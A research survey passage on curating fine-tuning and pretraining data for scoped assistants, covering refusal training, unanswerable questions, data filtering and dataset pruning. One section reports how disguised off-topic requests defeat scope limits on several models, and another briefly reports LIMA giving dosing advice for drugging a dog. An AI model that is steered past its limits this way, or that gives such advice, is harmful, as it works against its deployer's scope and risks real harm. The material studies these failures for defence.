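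The maths experiment complicates the advice to use SFT when varied refusals are available. Even with six categories of refusals, SFT answered almost half of the new off-task requests, while Circuit Breakers answered 4 percent. On the permitted tasks, however, SFT refused almost nothing and gave better answers. If 950 of 1,000 requests were on-task, then at these rates SFT would answer about 24 of the 50 off-task requests and wrongly refuse almost no legitimate ones. Circuit Breakers would answer 2 off-task requests and wrongly refuse 152 legitimate ones, and the probe would answer 3 or 4 and wrongly refuse 38. SFT therefore looks like the better choice for a shop assistant, where an occasional off-task answer, such as a poem, does little harm.

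Circuit Breakers has wrongful refusal rates of 10 and 16 percent, the same as the system prompt. One would expect this from a method that tries to preserve the model's existing behaviour on permitted tasks, including its mistakes.

Variety in the training requests seems to matter more than their number. Most methods worked with as few as 128 requests, though results varied between tasks. Most could also teach a model to summarise news but refuse other summaries when the training data included examples of those refusals. Circuit Breakers was the hardest method to tune because small changes in the number of training steps or the choice of layers could greatly alter its results.

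### When users disguise the request

Some users will try to get around the limits by disguising an off-task request or by making a legitimate request first. Yunis and colleagues tested such attempts on Mistral 7B and found that system prompts and SFT held up poorly. Circuit Breakers, alone or after SFT, and the probe did better, but the probe also refused more legitimate requests. None of the methods was close to reliable.

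A possible reason is that SFT and DPO altered the model's activations mainly at the end of the request, whereas Circuit Breakers altered them throughout. A rule that depends on the last few words may be easier to evade.

Lei and colleagues found a similar weakness in assistants that relied on system prompts. Llama 3.3 (70B) refused 70 percent of plainly off-topic questions but only 4 percent after another model rewrote them to look on-topic. Some commercial models from 2025 did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95 percent of both kinds and accepted about 95 percent or more of legitimate requests. GPT-5 refused 98 percent of the plain questions and 63 percent of the disguised ones.

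Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6 percent of plainly off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53 percent after it had answered one disguised off-topic question.

Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user request raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate to 98 percent for plain off-scope questions and 85 percent for disguised ones, and the model still accepted 98 percent of legitimate requests. The same reminder cut the share of legitimate requests that Google's Gemma 3 (27B) accepted from 74 percent to 37 percent. A reminder is easy to try, but developers have to test it on the particular model they use.

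These results give a baseline for a fine-tuned assistant, but they don't show whether pruning its training data would help or hurt.

### Questions the document almost answers

A documentation assistant can easily identify a request for a poem as off-task, but has more trouble detecting that a question on the topic of a retrieved document has no answer in it. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such questions, built from 2,000 news articles published between January and September 2024, 200 on each of ten topics.

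They produced the questions by making a language model guess:

1. The model lists the main claims in an article.
2. The researchers hide a third of the claims, and the model fills the gaps without seeing the article. They repeat this for the other claims, over several rounds.
3. The model discards any invented claim that the article happens to support.
4. It turns each remaining claim into a short question, and discards any question that the article can answer.

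For example, an article about American football injuries led to a question about why a team had drafted one of the injured players four years earlier, which the article does not discuss. The automatic labels agreed with human judgement on 95 percent of a sample of 216 questions, about half of them answerable. The unanswerable questions were also realistic, in that a search system would often return the original article even though it does not answer them. The best search model Peng and colleagues tried ranked that article first for 56 percent of these questions and in the top ten for 85 percent.

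They then gave six models each question with its article. A reply counted as correct if it made clear that the article had no answer. A reply that began with "yes" or "no" counted as wrong even if it made this clear later. The table gives the percentage of correct replies to about 10,100 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Basic prompt | Two worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
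| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9 | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

With the basic prompt, a model with 70 billion parameters did barely better than one with 8 billion. The other two prompts helped every model. Peng and colleagues attribute the results in the last column to reasoning, which larger models can use better, but that prompt also includes an instruction to say so if the document has no answer, which the basic prompt lacks. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it in the smaller models, may come from that instruction.

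These scores do not include wrongful refusals, so the table cannot show which prompt is best for real users. The researchers also chose recent news so that models could not answer from memory, but a question about a draft four years earlier concerns something the models may well have read about.

In a separate test, Peng and colleagues trained small classifiers on three models' internal activations to detect unanswerable questions. Each classifier was more accurate than the same model was when asked directly, and the one for Llama 3.2 3B was about as accurate as Llama 3.1 70B was when asked directly. The models' activations therefore seem to contain useful information about whether a document has the answer, but their responses often don't reflect it. This is a reason to expect training on refusals to help, though the researchers leave such fine-tuning to future work.

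### Removing a subject from pretraining

Developers who want to remove the ability itself have to start earlier, with the pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of a large collection of educational web pages and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for subjects that developers may want to keep out of a model for safety. For some models, they deleted every document that a classifier marked as medical. For others, they kept the documents and either hid only the medical words or let the model read those words without learning to predict them.

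Hiding the words worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in other subjects held up, apart from a slight loss in biology.

The researchers then trained the largest models to hold conversations and asked them common health questions. Some replies had nothing to do with the question. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as a reply that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Another language model graded the answers, and those from the models trained with hidden words were at least ten times less likely to be rated correct than those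 from the unfiltered model. (The paper gives the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.) The models had lost their medical knowledge but still tried to answer, which is worse for a developer worried about hallucination than leaving the medical text in the training data.

The models needed further training to refuse, so Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on health questions paired with refusals and on Alpaca requests paired with normal answers. On new health questions, the model that had never seen the medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused few of the Alpaca requests. The model trained on data with whole documents deleted refused Alpaca requests almost as often as health questions.

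The researchers attribute this to a model's ability to easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not. Kang and colleagues similarly found that refusals work best when they are attached to unfamiliar questions. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them refuse one and discuss the other.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats, which were about 8 or 9 percent of the total under their stricter filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when scored by the probability they assigned to each possible answer. But they could use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. Removing a subject from pretraining would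 therefore not stop a documentation assistant from discussing it if a user pasted in an article about it. The tests required the models to pick an answer, and the models had no conversational training, so the results don't show whether they would refuse or invent something in ordinary use.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models did not regain the missing knowledge when trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid Circuit Breakers in a model that still had the knowledge. Developers who teach a model to decline should probably do so last, or retest the model after any later training.

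Other studies use measures other than a model's answers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia and reported the model's prediction error and how quickly it relearned the subject. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters that learned nothing from after that year. The model gave lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones.

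In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, then asked it to explain modern concepts. It described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Grigorian and Yaghoobian value such inventions as a way to study nineteenth-century thought, but the same behaviour in a customer-service assistant would be hallucination.

### A dataset for a documentation assistant

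Suppose a company sells a backup program and wants an assistant that answers only from its documentation. The company has 6,000 training examples, each with a user's request, a passage from the documentation and an answer. In 4,000 of them, the passage supports the answer. In another 500, the question is about the program, but the writer answered it even though the passage does not. The other 1,500 are general requests from an old instruction dataset, 100 in each of 15 categories. The table shows how the company might treat each group.

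| Request | Passage supplied | Original answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I restore a single file? | Restoring files | The correct steps | Keep |
| Write a script that runs a backup every night. | Command-line options | A working script | Keep: it asks for code, but it is on-task |
| Can I back up to a tape drive? | Supported disks, with no mention of tape | "Yes, just connect it" | Keep the question and answer that the passage does not mention tape drives |
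| Can I back up to a tape drive? | Using tape drives | The correct steps | Keep |
| How do I restore a file in a rival program? | Restoring files | Steps from memory | Keep the question, with a refusal |
| Write a poem about autumn. | Restoring files | A poem | Keep the request, with a refusal |
| 80 more requests for poems | Various | Poems | Delete |

The two tape-drive examples belong together because they share a question, so the model can get both right only by using the passage. If the company deleted the one without an answer, as a filter for unsupported content might, the remaining examples would suggest that every question about the program has an answer.

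For the general requests, the company could keep 20 requests from each of 12 categories, with refusals as the answers, delete the other 960 from those categories, and set aside the last three categories for testing. It would train on 4,740 examples, of which 740, or about 16 percent, would be refusals. Leaving the poems in with their original answers would be the worst choice, because it would train the assistant to do what the company doesn't want.

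The figure of 16 percent is a guess. Yunis and colleagues used equal numbers of on-task and off-task requests and kept them equal when they changed the size of the dataset, so their results don't show how small the share of refusals can be. Too many refusals could make the assistant decline legitimate questions, as happened with Recall Rewrite on UnknownBench.

The company should therefore measure how often the finished assistant refuses requests from the three unseen categories, how often it reports that a passage has no answer, and how often it wrongly refuses a question that the documentation covers. It could also train a second copy on only the 4,000 answered examples, which would take little compute and provide the comparison that Yunis and colleagues left out.

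## What small curated datasets lose in coverage and robustness

Keeping only a small, high-scoring part of a dataset can reduce a model's coverage, the range of requests it handles well, and its robustness, how well it copes with unusual or hostile prompts. The company with the backup program can delete most of the poems in its training data because its assistant should never write one. Developers of a general assistant can't rule out tasks this way, so any example they prune might have been the model's only practice at something users will ask for. These losses are in addition to those from pruning for accuracy, which can weaken instruction following, reduce the number of supported claims, increase wrongful refusals and, if only the best-known facts remain, lower accuracy on less familiar ones.

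Most researchers who study these losses measure general ability and do not count false claims, so their results bear on hallucination only indirectly.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) is the best-known case for small datasets. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples: 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers were testing their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use.

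Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. This comparison shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 mediocre ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the two datasets also differ in the source and quality of their answers.

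Experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tested the quality, variety and number of training examples separately, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points. The filtered examples also gave clearly better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference. But the additional examples came from the same source, so the experiment did not test whether a wider range of examples would have helped.

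LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations with more than one exchange. In 6 of 10 test conversations, the model stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer conversations and retrained it, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. Adding another six examples greatly improved its answers to requests for a particular structure, such as a marketing plan with named sections.

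The researchers take this as evidence that the base model already had the abilities. It is also evidence that a small dataset can easily leave a gap. If a filter had dropped those 30 conversations from a larger dataset, the model would have failed in most long conversations, and a test of single answers would not have revealed the problem.

LIMA was also weak on safety. Its training set had only 13 examples of partly or fully refusing a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. For example, it gave dosing advice to a user who planned to drug a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

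The LIMA paper did not measure factual accuracy. In one conversation it prints, LIMA's story about the Moon landing has Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the surface before Neil Armstrong, although the same answer had already credited Armstrong with the first step.

Unknown facts can still do harm in a small dataset, because developers often make up for its size with more passes through the data. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth. Accuracy began to fall at about that stage in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

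### Quality with and without variety

Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than the variety of their prompts. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, made a cleaner comparison by selecting different subsets from the same pool. They measure the diversity of a subset *A* of a pool *V* as

*d*(*A*) = Σ max sim(*a*, *v*)

The sum runs over every example *v* in the pool, and the maximum selects the example *a* in the subset whose prompt is most similar to *v*'s. If the pool contains hundreds of recipes and the subset contains nothing like a recipe, each recipe adds only a small amount to the total.

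Their method, QDIT, builds the subset one example at a time. At each step it adds the example with the highest value of

(1 − α) × (increase in *d*) + α × (quality score)

Setting α to 1 selects by quality alone. Bukharin and colleagues set it to 0.7 for four pools and 0.9 for the fifth, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each subset. They used Claude 2 to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. In the table, a score above 1 means more wins than losses. The last three columns cover only the hardest tenth of the prompts, as measured by a reward model.

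| Pool and number kept | Random, all prompts | Quality, all prompts | QDIT, all prompts | Random, hardest | Quality, hardest | QDIT, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 10,000 | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 10,000 | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed, 10,000 | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
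| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

Adding diversity improved the average score in all five pools, though the gain on UltraChat was negligible. On the hardest prompts, it helped in four pools and slightly hurt results in the mixed one. This is reasonable evidence that diversity improves a model's weakest answers.

There is less evidence that selecting by quality alone harms answers to the hardest prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found that quality selection did worse than random selection on these prompts in two pools, but in LMSYS-Chat the difference was only 0.005. When they graded the answers with the reward model instead of Claude, quality selection improved the worst tenth in every pool. However, they appear to have used the same reward model to choose the data in four of the five pools, so that result is hardly independent.

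The subsets also differed on DROP, a test of questions about supplied passages. With UltraChat, the model trained on a random subset scored 26.2. Selecting by quality alone lowered the score to 17.0, and selecting for diversity as well raised it to 26.7. The pattern was similar with Alpaca, but in the mixed pool and Dolly, quality selection scored 6 or 7 points higher than random selection. The same kind of filter can therefore remove useful training on passages from one pool and improve it in another, so a developer has to test for this each time.

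Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a diverse subset of training data is more likely to contain something close to a given test prompt. In one example, the test prompt asked for help with a short video. The diverse subset included a similar request about a nutrition video, and the model trained on it offered useful ideas. The subset selected only for quality had nothing related, and the model trained on it repeated the user's requirements back. Bukharin and colleagues caution that it is hard to attribute the improvement directly to such matches.

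### Random subsets of very large pools

Si and colleagues compared NOVA with other data selection methods, but not with random selection. Other researchers have found random selection surprisingly hard to beat in tests of general ability, especially when there is a lot of data to choose from.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares six methods of selecting 10,000 training examples with five random subsets of the same size. The examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million, and from the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. The table gives average scores for four of the methods across tests of reasoning, maths, coding, exam knowledge and instruction following. The cross-entropy method keeps the examples that the model predicts worst. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least like those it has already chosen, and ZIP selects examples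 with little repetition between them.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes, Qwen 2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the data | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |
| Five random subsets | 51.6 to 54.0 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 58.5 to 59.6 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
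| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |

No method beat the best random subset by a full point. On OpenHermes, IFD and cross-entropy did worse than the worst random subset with both models. Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. The ranges in the table are better evidence, because the significance test seems to pool scores from very different benchmarks, which would hide all but the largest differences.

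Fine-tuning on the subset IFD selected from OpenHermes also reduced exam knowledge. Qwen 2 scored 70.2 percent on MMLU before fine-tuning and about 68 percent after training on any of the random subsets, but only 56.7 percent after training on the IFD subset. Selecting from WildChat with IFD caused no such loss. Xia and colleagues found that the instructions IFD picked from OpenHermes were very short, averaging 42 tokens, while selection by cross-entropy tended to pick simple instructions with long answers.

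They then sorted OpenHermes into clusters and used each of the four quality-scoring methods to select the highest-scoring examples within each cluster. This improved the average in six of eight cases, by almost 5 points in one case, but all eight results were still below the average of the random subsets.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used each method to select 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection and tested it on seven benchmarks, including SQuAD, which tests answers to questions about a supplied passage, and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general requests. For the balanced random subset, they took equal numbers of examples from each source dataset until the smaller ones ran out.

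| Selection method | Average of seven tests | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 47.5 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| Highest prediction error | 36.6 | 80.3 | 5.6 |
| Human-designed mixture (Tülu 2) | 49.5 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 89.0 | 45.6 |

IFD produced the best score on general requests and by far the worst on questions about a passage, the skill a documentation assistant needs most. Format may explain part of the low score, since SQuAD's reference answers are short phrases and a model trained on chatty answers may put the correct phrase inside a longer answer. Even so, a developer who tested only on general requests would have chosen IFD without seeing how poorly it did on passage questions.

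A larger pool of data made some selectors worse. When Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for one task at a time, IFD's average score fell from 38.7 with a pool of 200,000 to 35.8 with the full pool. This is probably because a larger pool contains more examples of the kind a selector ranks highly, so the top-ranked examples are more alike.

The exception was RDS+, which also beat random selection at every dataset size tested. It starts from sample prompts for the tasks the model should learn and finds training examples that the base model represents similarly. It selects examples for each task in turn, so no single task can fill the dataset. Training on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6 percent of the pool, matched training on the full pool.

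RDS+ needs representative sample prompts, however. Ivison and colleagues used it to select 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, using only prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult general requests. The model trained on them scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4 for balanced random selection. But it scored lower than random selection on SQuAD (66.3 compared with 87.4) and on TyDi QA, which has questions in many languages (49.4 compared with 68.8). Since the dataset had nearly a million examples, the model's coverage narrowed because of the selection rule, not the dataset's size.

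Results can also change with the number of examples kept. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested several selectors on smaller datasets with LLaMA 7B. IFD was the best method on AlpacaEval when they kept 5,000 examples from Dolly, but the worst when they kept 10,000. Only DEITA, which skips examples too similar to those it has already chosen, consistently beat random selection on that benchmark. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on any subset.

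### How a cutoff can empty a category

A made-up example shows why a random subset can be better than a carefully scored one. Suppose a developer has 20,000 training examples and keeps the top 5 percent by a quality score that favours long, detailed answers. Two small categories call for short answers: questions about a supplied passage, and questions with a false premise, where the answer should point out the mistake. The table compares a single cutoff with three kinds of quota.

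| Category | Full dataset | Top 5% overall | Top 5% of each category | At least 50 of each | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 9,000 | 720 | 450 | 426 | 200 |
| Writing | 6,000 | 240 | 300 | 284 | 200 |
| Code | 4,000 | 40 | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Questions about a passage | 800 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| Questions with a false premise | 200 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

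The single cutoff removes every example of two skills that help prevent hallucination. When a user asks a question with a false premise, the model may well give a long, detailed explanation, because that is mostly what it was trained on. A random 5 percent sample would contain about 40 passage questions and 10 false-premise questions, and the chance of it missing all 200 false-premise questions is about 1 in 30,000.

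Taking the top 5 percent of each category keeps the original proportions and still removes the worst examples. However, it replaces 270 explanations that score above the overall cutoff with lower-scoring examples from other categories. Ten false-premise questions may also be too few. LIMA learned to hold a conversation from only 30 example dialogues, but it was much larger than most models in pruning experiments. A minimum of 50 examples per category allows for the possibility that smaller models may need more.

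Taking equal numbers from each category goes too far, because all 200 false-premise questions stay in, including the badly answered ones. When Bukharin and colleagues took equal numbers from each cluster of UltraChat, the average score was slightly lower than with QDIT, and performance on the hardest prompts was much worse. They note that some clusters may consist mostly of poor examples, and that clustering is difficult in large, unbalanced datasets.

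Quotas also protect only the categories someone has defined. An automatic method that groups prompts by meaning would probably put "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" with other questions about Einstein. The question has a false premise, since he won for his work on the photoelectric effect, but a quota for the Einstein cluster would not protect it.

### When a small set is enough

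The main arguments for small datasets are that they cost less and work well when the base model already has the skills it needs.

Selecting a small training set can cost more than training on all the data. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on all of Alpaca would cost $15.60. Grading the examples with ChatGPT, as in AlpaGasus, would cost $12.66, DEITA's selection $33.80 and IFD's $111.15, before any training on the selected examples. Ivison and colleagues found that selection with RDS+ was worthwhile only for subsets of about 326,000 examples or more. Selection makes better financial sense for a developer who will train a much larger model, or several models, on the same subset. Some methods also add little computation. In Bukharin and colleagues' work, QDIT took about 2 percent of the computing needed for training, not counting the quality scores and prompt representations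 computed beforehand.

Xia and colleagues' maths results support the argument about existing skills. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, the Qwen 2 base model scored 72.4 percent. Training it on 10,000 random OpenHermes examples raised the score to between 81.7 and 83.5 percent, slightly better than the 80.1 percent it reached with the full dataset. The Llama 3 base model scored 55.1 percent. Random subsets left it between 53.9 and 59.7 percent, and none of the six selectors raised it above 61.6 percent, but the full dataset raised it to 73.2 percent.

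Llama 3 apparently had to learn more maths during fine-tuning, and 10,000 general examples did not contain enough of it. OpenHermes includes a collection of maths problems, whereas WildChat consists of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Training on all of WildChat, which is also large, left Llama 3 at 56.9 percent, so the longer training run alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

The case for a small dataset is stronger for facts than for skills. Training on more maths examples made Llama 3 better at maths, but learning more unknown facts made other models worse at recalling facts they already knew. A developer could therefore cut unfamiliar facts heavily while keeping plenty of examples of reasoning, conversation and answering from documents, but not by applying a single quality score to the whole dataset.

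### Whose writing a quality filter removes

Filters can also narrow coverage during pretraining, on a much larger scale. Developers start with billions of web pages and often keep those that resemble a reference collection they consider good. The experiments described here test which texts such filters reject, without training models on the remaining text.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, a simple classifier that learns to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to get high scores.

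Subject, style and length also affected the score. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, after the researchers adjusted for length and pronoun use. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

The filter's scores did not match factuality ratings of news sources, which may be the most important result for hallucination. A developer who uses such a filter to remove falsehoods is mostly selecting for formal writing on certain subjects.

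*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It tested ten filters for quality or for English. One of them, a set of rules developed for DeepMind's language model Gopher, rejects pages for features such as unusual length, repetition and too many symbols. The table shows the groups whose pages these rules removed most and least often.

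| Grouping | Most removed | Least removed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the website | Women's fashion, 47% | Law, 19% |
| Owner's occupation or role | Jewellery designer, 42% | Counsellor and hypnotherapist, 16% |
| Region | Eastern Asia, 31% | Northern Europe, 26% |

Some of this filtering is reasonable. Among the pages the researchers examined from heavily filtered subjects, those with low scores for English were often lists of product names that had probably accompanied pictures. Filtering also varied much less between regions than between subjects. But filters that check for English can remove English pages from countries where it is not the main language, partly because they treat each page as containing only one language.

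The effect of filtering on a model's answers has to be inferred. If a filter removes half the pages about a subject, some facts about it could fall below the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found, while removing worthless text elsewhere makes those facts more frequent in the remaining data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls it an open question whether quality filters help at all, and notes that the developers of several large pretraining collections did not use them.

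### Removing toxic text

Developers also remove insults, threats and other toxic text from pretraining data so that the model will not produce it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested toxicity and quality filters separately. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were worse at identifying it and less capable in general. That is a serious loss for a developer who wants the model to recognise and decline abusive requests. The same survey cites two 2021 studies in which removing toxic text marginalised dialects and mentions of minority groups.

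Toxic examples may also make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. The base models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output, but their internal activations also separated toxicity more clearly from other features, which made it easier to suppress.

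The researchers tested this with inference-time intervention, which adjusts a model's activations as it generates text and requires no further training. After the intervention, models trained on data that included toxic text had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than models trained on clean text. A base model trained on the toxic data and released without the intervention would be more toxic than one trained on clean text.

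Filtering does not always make refusals harder to learn. Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to have helped Rathi and Radford's filtered model learn to refuse health questions. But toxic text often uses ordinary words, so a model probably needs to see examples of it to recognise it.

Developers can also keep toxic text and label it as toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) added instructions to pretraining samples indicating how toxic each sample was. This reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61 percent, preserved accuracy on five standard language tasks, and slightly improved the model's ability to detect bias.

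## Alternatives to removing data, and errors that filtering cannot reach

Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled toxic text instead of filtering it out. Developers can also keep unknown facts in the training data, and either add something to the answers or change how the model learns from those facts. The table compares several of these options with deleting unknown claims.

| Option | Training answers | Does the model learn the new facts? | Extra work |
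|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unknown claims | Lose detail | No | Test every claim |
| Add notes about uncertain claims | Keep all detail | Yes | Test every claim |
| Hold the model close to an earlier copy of itself | Keep all detail | Yes | Run a second model during training |
| Train only the attention layers | Keep all detail | Hardly any | None |
| Penalise confidence in doubtful claims | Keep all detail | Yes, with less confidence | Extract and score claims |
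| Teach missing facts before SFT | Keep all detail | Yes | Find documents and pretrain further |
| Undo the largest parameter changes | Keep all detail | Yes | Compare parameters before and after |

### Marking doubt instead of deleting it

Wu and colleagues found that cutting uncertain claims from training answers (UNIT-cut) made a model more truthful but less informative. Their method UNIT tries to avoid this loss. It identifies uncertain claims in the same way, but leaves the human answer intact and adds a "reflection" section that lists those claims. A model trained on such answers should learn to end its own answers with a similar warning.

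The notes did not make the answers themselves more accurate. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on all of LFRQA, 49.8 percent of the claims in its biographies were true with UNIT and 50.2 percent with ordinary SFT. Across all the datasets they tried, neither truthfulness nor helpfulness changed significantly. UNIT is therefore useful only if its notes pick out the false claims. The researchers measured this as

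honesty balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of false claims flagged + share of true claims not flagged)

UNIT scored between 50.5 and 54.7 percent in 18 tests, where flagging claims at random would score 50 percent. A model that flagged 30 of every 100 false claims and 21 of every 100 true ones would score 54.5 percent. A reader could not rely on that model's warnings, or assume that a claim without a warning was true.

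The main problem seems to be the uncertainty measure, because uncertain claims are often true. Apart from a model trained on LIMA alone, the fine-tuned models separated high-uncertainty claims from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 59 to 72 percent. But even when Wu and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of each test claim directly and picked the best cutoff afterwards, they could separate true from false claims with only about 62 percent accuracy. They also acknowledge that the notes may give users more fact-checking to do.

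R-Tuning (refusal-aware instruction tuning) marks whole answers. It compares the base model's answer to each training question with the reference answer, then adds a statement that the model is sure if they match and unsure if they don't. This test is coarse for facts that the model recalls only some of the time. Those were the most useful training facts in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Teaching a model to doubt them or decline questions about them risks over-refusal, much as relabelling unknown facts with "I don't know" led to the loss of some correct answers.

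Selective abstention learning (SEAL) works on single tokens. It adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary and uses that token's probability as a warning that the next part of an answer is doubtful. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) compared SEAL with ordinary SFT on three base models. SEAL's average score on three factual tests was 2.1 points higher than SFT's for Qwen 3 8B, 1.0 lower for Qwen 3 4B and almost the same for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper reports accuracy but not wrongful refusals, so the comparison doesn't show whether SEAL makes a model too cautious.

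### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Another option is to limit the damage that unknown facts do to existing knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested a method called self-distillation in their rebuilt forgetting experiment. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, minimising

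*L*(*θ*) = *L*_task(*θ*) + *λL*_distill(*θ*; *θ*₁)

where *θ* stands for the parameters in training and *θ*₁ for the teacher's. *L*_task is the ordinary SFT error. *L*_distill is the average, over the tokens *j* of the training answers, of

*τ*² × KL(softmax(*z*₁,ⱼ / *τ*) ‖ softmax(*zⱼ* / *τ*))

Here *z*₁,ⱼ and *zⱼ* are the scores that the teacher and the model in training give to every possible token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The weight *λ* was 1. The temperature *τ* was 0.5, which puts more emphasis on the most likely tokens.

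Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece. The first term rewards the model for answering Greece, while the second penalizes large changes to the probabilities of all the countries. The model can still learn the answer, but its answers about Milan change less.

The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in percent. Old facts are those that the base model could reliably recall and that were not in the training data.

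| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
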